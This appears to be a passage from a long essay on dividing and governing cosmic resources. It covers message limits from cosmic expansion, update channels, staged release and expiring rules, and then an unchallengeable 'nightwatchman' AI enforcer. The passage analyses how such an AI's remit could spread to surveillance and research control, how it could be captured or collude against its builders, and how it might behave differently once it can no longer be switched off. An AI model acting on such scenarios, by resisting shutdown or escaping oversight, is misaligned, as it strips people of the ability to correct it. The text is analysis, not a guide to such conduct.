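| Distance today | Last message that could ever arrive | Last message that could bring a reply |
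|---|---|---|
| 13 billion light years (about half of the reachable galaxies are nearer) | 4 billion years from now | already too late |
| 10 billion light years | 8 billion years from now | already too late |
| 1 billion light years | 48 billion years from now | 36 billion years from now |
| 50 million light years (the Virgo cluster) | 100 billion years from now | 88 billion years from now |
| 10 million light years | 128 billion years from now | 116 billion years from now |

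The nearest groups of galaxies would be the last to move out of reach, after the 150 billion years given earlier, though Ord also cites calculations of 100 billion and 175 billion. In practice, the limits come earlier than the table suggests, because a message sent just before the deadline would take almost forever to arrive. Its light would also stretch to ever longer wavelengths, which is why everything outside our own group will eventually become invisible, according to *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007).

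These limits also rule out a vote by everyone. For a galaxy to take part, a probe must first reach it, the settlers' votes must travel to Earth, and the result must travel back. Signals can reach at most 16.5 billion light years, so all three trips are possible only for galaxies within 5.5 billion light years of Earth. Those make up about 740 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, or one in 27, and even there the settlers would have to vote as soon as they arrived.

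The dates assume that dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion accelerate, keeps a constant density. Measurements by DESI, a survey of millions of galaxies, provide what *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) calls "statistically non-negligible evidence" that this density changes over time. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that some of the data hint at a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. If the expansion merely stopped accelerating, Ord's limit would disappear, and a message could eventually reach any galaxy.

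### Fixed rules and rules open to update

Fixed rules need no keys, receivers or signers, and they suit a simple seed probe whose only rule is a list of stars. However, any mistake in them is permanent. An update channel lets the parties repair mistakes, but thieves can capture it for as long as it stays open. The channel becomes less useful over time, because the parties will find most mistakes early, while the risk of capture keeps growing.

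Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rules contain a serious mistake. While a channel for updates is open, the remaining risk halves every thousand years as people find and fix problems, but thieves have a 0.1% chance of capturing the channel in each thousand years. If the parties never open a channel, the risk of a mistake stays at 20%. If they leave it open for a million years, the chance of capture is about 63%. If they close it after 7,000 years, the total risk is about 0.9%, which is close to the minimum. The figures are invented, and the total assumes that a mistake and a capture are equally bad, but the example suggests that the parties should allow updates at first and then stop.

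A distant receiver could enforce the closing date even if a thief backdated a message. If the parties closed the channel 7,000 years after launch, a receiver 2.5 million light years away should reject any message from Earth that arrives more than 2,507,000 years after launch, because it must have been sent after the channel closed.

### Releasing the cosmos in stages

Staged release lets the parties correct mistakes without an update channel. They would open part of the cosmos, see what went wrong, and put better rules in the probes that left for the next part. Those probes would need no receiver, so nobody could send them forged messages.

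The schedule described earlier, which releases a tenth now, a tenth after a century and another after a millennium, may be too fast for this. If probes travel at 80% of light speed, the parties could learn within a century only about places less than 44 light years away, which contain roughly 1,500 stars. They would then release another 2 billion galaxies based on that evidence. After a thousand years, they would know about places up to 444 light years away.

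The first tenth is also too large for a test. If the parties released the nearest galaxies first, it would extend more than 7 billion light years, and news of a failure at its edge would take billions of years to return. A better first stage might be a sphere 1,000 light years in radius, which one critic of *AI 2040*'s scheme proposed, with later shells released one at a time. The parties could have reports from the whole sphere after 2,250 years. They could even wait 5.6 million years for reports from Andromeda before releasing anything beyond it, and lose only about 0.1% of the reachable galaxies. Slow failures, such as a colony whose values drift over ten million years, would still go undetected.

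Staged release doesn't correct colonies that have already left, and it works only if something keeps their descendants out of the unreleased regions. The parties near the Sun would also have to keep cooperating through every stage.

### Rules that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues for temporary rules because he worries that advanced AI could make commitments bind forever. He suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them after a set time, such as 20 years, or after a set amount of computation, which would track the pace of AI better than a calendar. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications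 satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill finds temporary commitments especially attractive for questions people don't yet know how to answer, including how to use space resources. Intelsat's members could renegotiate because they still controlled the satellites, but nobody could reclaim a galaxy from settlers who had arrived under terms that later expired. Temporary rules therefore work best for decisions the parties have not yet carried out, such as when to launch.

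Even there, an expiry date can bring back the race. Game theorists show this by backward induction, working out the last move first and reasoning back to the beginning. In the launch example, an even split gives each party 0.5, a race gives each 0.4, and a successful cheat gets 0.9 and leaves the other with 0.1. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a secret launch in time, and the other party then launches too, so both get 0.4. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. Under a permanent agreement, waiting is worth 0.5, so neither party cheats.

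Now suppose that the agreement bans launches for three years and then ends, and that both parties expect a race afterwards.

- **Year three:** A party that waits gets only 0.4, because the race is about to begin. A secret launch is worth 0.45, so it launches. If it expects the other to launch as well, waiting is worth even less, 0.37.
- **Year two:** Both know that year three will end in a race, so waiting is again worth 0.4 and launching 0.45.
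- **Year one:** The same comparison applies, and both launch on the first day.

MacAskill argues that rivals who can detect each other's cheating face a repeated game, in which cooperation is much easier. That advantage disappears if they know which round is the last, so a 90% chance of detection that protects a permanent agreement can't protect a temporary one.

The parties could avoid this if they expected to renew the agreement. If renewal has probability q and leads to the even split, waiting in the last year is worth 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q), which is at least 0.45 when q is at least one half. Each party must then believe that renewal is at least as likely as not, so a rumour that talks are failing could start the race. A party that expects to fall behind may also launch early, because a stronger rival will demand better terms at renewal.

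A safer arrangement would keep launches banned after expiry until the parties agreed on new terms, so the expiry date would no longer start a race. But a party that preferred delay could then refuse every proposal, and the ban itself would be a permanent rule. The parties could also make the allocation permanent and let only the other rules expire, such as those on taxes or how closely a nightwatchman monitors industry.

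Forethought also suggests an expiry date for its nightwatchmen. They would switch off after 150 billion years, when no colony could reach another group of galaxies and there would be little left to race for. Forethought adds that even fewer people would live under surveillance if civilisation put off most of its activity for billions of years. A nightwatchman should measure the universe's expansion before it switches off, because other groups might still be within reach if dark energy is fading.

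Colonies within the same galaxy group, however, never lose contact. Gravity will have merged the Milky Way and Andromeda, and their stars will stay within reach of one another long after every other group has moved out of reach. If the nightwatchmen there switched off on a known date, after guarding the colonies for 150 billion years, the colonies could then attack each other, and each would have reason to strike first. Forethought's switch-off would be safe within a group only if the colonies had already built some other government that could keep the peace.

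## The enforcing AI as a world government

If colonies would need another government after their nightwatchmen switched off, the nightwatchmen must have been doing part of a government's work. Forethought wants every inhabited star system, including ours, to have an enforcer that nobody can challenge. In our system, nearly 200 states, nine of them with nuclear weapons, would have to accept an AI that could defeat them all.

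### The powers an enforcer needs

To uphold an allocation, an AI would need the power to monitor all large industry, halt launches, defeat any party or alliance that tried to disable it or launch by force, and approve new AI systems. Forethought's nightwatchman would have all four powers.

An enforcer that monitored industry poorly would need to be stronger to compensate. To be twice as strong as everyone else combined, it would need two thirds of the system's industry, and to be ten times as strong, about 91%. An enforcer that monitored closely might need only 1%, because it could stop a rival factory while the factory was still small. The parties would therefore have to choose between giving the enforcer most of the industry and letting it monitor nearly everything.

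Conditions that favour defence would push them towards the second. If rebels who had dug in could hold out against a much larger force, the enforcer would have to step in before the rebels had built anything worth defending.

### Whether that makes it a government

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows. A nightwatchman would fit most of this definition, since colonists could keep their own police but only with weapons it tolerated. But engineers can't make it legitimate, because Weber meant that people accept the state's claim to rule. An enforcer that nobody had accepted would just be the strongest armed body in the system.

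In one respect, Forethought's AI would do less than the nightwatchman state Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It would leave ordinary crime to the colonists, who could end up under a local dictator. In other respects it would do more, since Nozick's state doesn't approve new inventions or inspect every factory. Nozick also compared taxing people's earnings to forced labour, so a nightwatchman that taxed colonies to pay for science would go well beyond his limits.

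Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton best describes the enforcing AI. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a set of norms with effective means of enforcement. An AI enforcing an allocation of cosmic resources would qualify because it has to uphold a division of territory, which it can't do unless it stays supreme. Enforcing AIs in different galaxies could form a singleton without being in contact, as long as they all enforced the same code.

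### Why a narrow remit might not stay narrow

Forethought's reply to fears of such power is that the nightwatchman would enforce only a few rules. But preventing evasion of even one rule requires control over whatever could defeat the enforcer, and that can spread a long way:

1. The rule forbids launches without a nightwatchman on board.
2. Colonists could build a launcher in secret, so the enforcer must inspect factories.
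3. A capable AI could help them hide a factory, so the enforcer must approve AI systems.
4. Colonists could train such an AI on ordinary computers, so the enforcer must check what computers are running.
5. Colonists could study how to defeat the enforcer, so it must restrict some research, and perhaps some conversations.

The enforcer's goal is the same at every step. Forethought's sketch already includes steps 2 to 4. Forethought says the nightwatchman must detect attempts to disable it, and even a peaceful campaign to abolish it could count as one.

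As with the search for vacuum decay triggers, how far the spread went would depend on how large and expensive the dangerous technology was. An online commenter suggested that scrutiny could also vary with what people can do, so that a farming settlement would go almost unwatched while a laboratory for building new machines quickly would be watched more closely. This would not help much if a few people with a small computer could design a way past the enforcer.

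### Separating power from permission

An enforcer may be able to do far more than it is allowed to. Most armies could overthrow their governments, but law, habit and doubt about whether other soldiers would join in usually stop them. An AI would need equivalent restraints in its design.

Structured transparency, the idea behind a treaty AI that reports only whether a party has complied, is one attempt to limit what an enforcing AI can reveal. A nightwatchman AI could read every computer in a colony but be unable to report anything except a forbidden launcher. Colonists who criticised their rulers would then have much less to fear from it than from an ordinary secret police.

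This separation would stop the enforcer from using its access for other purposes, but it would not reduce the permissions the enforcer needs. If upholding the allocation requires the power to reject new AI systems, the designers have to grant it, and a proof that a rejection followed the rules would not help the colony whose AI the enforcer rejected.

### How it could go wrong

The greatest opportunity for capture comes while the parties are building the system. Until now, anyone seizing a state has needed thousands of people willing to fight and work for them. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that advanced AI could remove this check. Human labour would lose its value, and the army and the whole economy could in principle be aligned to a single person. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill adds that even democratic countries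 could become autocratic once they no longer needed their people's work or military service.

A party that controlled a half-built enforcer could take it over without a backdoor, by refusing to hand it to the others. To guard against coups in general, Forethought proposes limits on how far AI may assist them, several competing suppliers of military AI, and credible promises to share the benefits. MacAskill prefers that several countries develop the most advanced AI together. A joint project to build an enforcer would probably need all of these measures in place before the states gave up any weapons.

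An enforcing AI could also misinterpret its mandate even if no one had captured it. Suppose half the settlers in a system declare independence and keep the factories. If the AI interpreted its duty to protect property narrowly, it might do nothing while the rebels used the old owner's title to claim more stars, but if it interpreted the duty broadly, it would have to judge every revolution.

Even an enforcer that applied its rules perfectly would depend on people for some facts, such as who owns a star or how a vote came out. Officials who kept those records could misuse the enforcer without changing its code. If they removed a colony from the register of owners, the enforcer would treat the colonists as trespassers, whereas human police sent to clear a whole town might ask questions or refuse.

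Light lag would make the records easier to abuse. Someone on Earth could sell a title to a star in Andromeda while an agent there sold the same star to a different buyer, and the local nightwatchman would learn of the sale in Andromeda 2.5 million years before it learned of the one on Earth. The parties could recognize only one register per galaxy and have rivals keep it jointly, but those registrars would still decide who owned what.

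### A government that nobody could overthrow

Revolts have ended many bad governments on Earth, but no revolt could succeed against an enforcer that kept a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought itself is glad that no past government could make its laws permanent.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a one in 10,000 chance of turning tyrannical in any century. If people overthrow tyrannies after 200 years on average, they live under tyranny about 0.02% of the time over the long run. If they can never overthrow the government, the chance that it has become a permanent tyranny reaches 63% after a million years.

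The enforcer can't simply leave room for a just revolt, because a gang could use the same opening to send probes to a neighbour's stars. To tell the two apart, it would need to make far more judgements than a narrow code allows.

Avi Parrack, whose comment about restrained systems Forethought quotes, long opposed strong government in space because it might become corrupt, or merely incompetent, and nobody could remove it. Parrack has since warmed to the idea, though very cautiously, because catastrophes in advanced civilisations might be too terrible to risk. In Parrack's sketch, the government would watch only what it had to and change along with the culture of the people it governed. It would gain power gradually, in exchange for better assurances. AI systems with tight limits and few privileges would hold the weapons, and the people they protected would have wealth and freedom but no comparable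 force.

Forethought supports an enforcer only with strong guarantees of a narrow code. How strong they should be depends on what would happen without an enforcer. A party that accepted Binder's 25% estimate for vacuum decay, and expected some colony to eventually trigger it if it could, would face a 25% risk of losing almost everything. It might accept an enforcer with a 10% chance of becoming a tyrant, if it thought tyranny no worse than destruction. A party that thought vacuum decay impossible and only wanted to protect its share should demand a much lower chance of tyranny. The two parties might therefore disagree about whether to switch the system on, even after examining the same proofs and tests.

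### Four ways to distribute the power

The parties could give the powers to one central treaty AI, to identical nightwatchmen, to several AI systems that can veto one another, or to nobody. The table compares how much power each arrangement concentrates.

| Arrangement | Who holds the decisive force | What someone must capture to control everything | What it leaves unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central treaty AI | one system near the Sun | that system, before the probes leave | whatever distant colonies do |
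| Identical nightwatchmen | one copy in each settled system | the shared design, before launch | little, unless the design has a flaw |
| Several AIs with mutual vetoes | rival systems in each place | all of them | any breach that one of them protects |
| No enforcer, defence-dominant conditions | whoever settled each system | every system separately | first settlement, cruelty, disasters that spread |

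A central treaty AI concentrates the most power near the Sun, but its reach falls with distance. It could control which probes left and under what terms, but once they were far away, it would be no better able to enforce those terms than any other distant court.

Identical nightwatchmen are more centralised than they look. *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency*, an essay on spacefaring civilisation, warns that a distributed network can still serve a single will. Anyone who captured the common design before launch would control every colony, while someone who captured one nightwatchman after launch would control only its system and whatever that system's unsupervised probes could reach.

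Mutual vetoes would make abuse much less likely. Suppose three parties each build an AI, each AI has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and nobody may use force unless all three AIs agree. Abuse then requires all three to be corrupt, a chance of about one in 8,000. But there is also a 14% chance that at least one is corrupt and would block action against a real breach. The United Nations Security Council has the same weakness, since each of its five permanent members can veto enforcement against itself. If the accused party's AI lost its veto, the other two could convict an innocent party and divide its share.

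Vetoes work better for launches. If any one of the three AIs could refuse to open a jointly held launcher, a mistaken refusal would only delay a probe, and a delay loses very little. The parties could therefore let a single AI block a launch but require all three to agree before anyone used force.

Vetoes would not remove the need for the four powers either. If the three AIs started out equally strong and one grew 10% a year faster than the others, it would be stronger than both combined in just over seven years. Each would have to watch the others' factories and new AI systems, and all three would have to refrain from colluding against the people who built them.

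The last arrangement has no enforcer and relies on each owner to defend its own territory. *Celestial Anarchy*, a paper on property in space, argues that private owners could enforce their rights without a state, because they have done so on Earth where no state protected them. This argument best fits galaxies that their owners have already settled and fortified. In the first wave, most owners would not yet be there to defend their territory. Dividing territory among many owners would prevent one tyrant from taking everything, but each system could still have its own absolute ruler.

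### Deudney's warning and Crawford's reply

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argued that people should not settle the solar system in the foreseeable future. He feared wars over resources, asteroids turned into weapons, and colonists evolving to have little in common with humanity. He doubted that people could build institutions strong enough to prevent these dangers.

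Deudney does favour a substantial world government on Earth to deal with threats such as nuclear war, but he fears that space settlement would corrupt it. Such a government would have little reason to build up its capacity for violence unless it had outside enemies, and if it faced armed colonies it might become a tyranny in the name of safety. He would put off settlement for at least several centuries. On Ord's figures, that delay would lose very few galaxies, though someone would still have to stop other parties from launching meanwhile.

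In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2022) replies that federal government could avoid both war and tyranny. Crawford points out that a federation leaves local matters to its members and handles only what they can't manage alone, and that its levels of government check one another. It can also grow, as the United States did when it admitted Hawaii in 1959. If new colonies belonged to an interplanetary federation from their founding, they would never be the outside enemies that Deudney fears, and the federation could protect colonists' rights against local rulers.

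Crawford dismisses the objection that the solar system is too large for a federation, using Deudney's own measure of distance, the time a message takes. A message reaches Mars in at most 20 minutes and Pluto in about five hours, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. By the same measure, other galaxies are far too distant to share a parliament with the solar system. A federation might still govern everyone near the Sun, where the parties would build an enforcer.

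A nightwatchman on every probe would, like Crawford's scheme, put each colony under common rules from its first day. But it would lack the second level of government, strong enough to resist the first, that Crawford relies on to prevent tyranny. Its narrow code would also not protect colonists from a local dictator who stopped short of causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

The history of the United States also illustrates a risk of perfect enforcement. Crawford acknowledges that the constitution of 1787 left slavery unresolved, probably because the 13 states could not have agreed on how to resolve it, and that a civil war followed. He cites the argument that federation still prevented many other wars. But the constitution also required states to return people who escaped from slavery. An unbeatable AI built in 1787 to uphold the agreed terms on property might have kept returning them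 for as long as the slaveholding states refused an amendment.

### Who would have to agree

At a minimum, everyone able to launch a probe would have to accept the enforcer or be unable to resist it. Requiring wider agreement would make the system more legitimate but harder to start. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept would be about 14%. Each state could also demand a larger share in return for its signature.

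Some states will probably refuse. China and Russia have declined to join the US-led Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, and the Stimson Center's *The booming wild west space economy faces a rules deficit* comments that traffic rules don't work "if only your friends stop at red lights". *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) concludes from the history of treaties on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. A treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, and the Outer Space Treaty leaves all states free to explore and use space, so an enforcer that stopped a refusing state's launch would be taking away a freedom that the state still had under international law.

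Nozick considered a similar problem on a smaller scale, in which a protection agency dominates a territory where a few independent people insist on enforcing their own rights. He argued that the agency may forbid them to use methods that put its clients at risk, but must compensate them, for example by protecting them too. By that reasoning, the parties could stop a refusing state from launching unsupervised probes, but would have to protect its people, reserve its share of the cosmos, and let it launch under supervision whenever it chose. The state would then lose only the ability to launch unsupervised. This offer would still be worthless to people who wanted, above all, to live where no enforcer could reach them, and the parties couldn't grant them that without giving up the guarantee for everyone else.

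People might also object to the terms that the enforcer would make permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI would determine permanent rights over galaxies. A poor country might reject an allocation backed by an unbeatable enforcer, even if it would accept the same allocation expecting to renegotiate it later.

Colonists would know the rules before they left, but their children would not have chosen them. Crawford disputes the claim that colonies will stay free because nobody would willingly move to a tyranny. He points out that most immigrants to the United States moved to a country that already had a stable government, and that tyrannical governments on Earth might found colonies of their own. Colonists also could not escape nightwatchmen by moving, since every destination would have one.

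If the people governed by an enforcer could vote on its rules, someone would have to decide who counts as a voter, and Forethought leaves that question open. With a tiny fraction of its star's energy, a colony could create ten billion digital minds and outvote everyone on Earth. Giving each mind one vote would give the most power to whoever created the most minds, but deciding in advance who can vote would exclude nearly everyone who would ever live under the rules.

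The parties could also ask for consent in steps. A reader of Forethought's essay proposed increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and repeating this several times before anyone received a share of the stars. The reader counted about nine steps before people would be dividing up the Sun's whole output, though Ord's figure implies about 13 from humanity's present energy use. States could test an enforcer at each step while they still had the weapons to switch it off, and refuse the next step if it exceeded its remit. But these tests would not show how it would behave once states had given up those weapons and it no longer risked being switched off.
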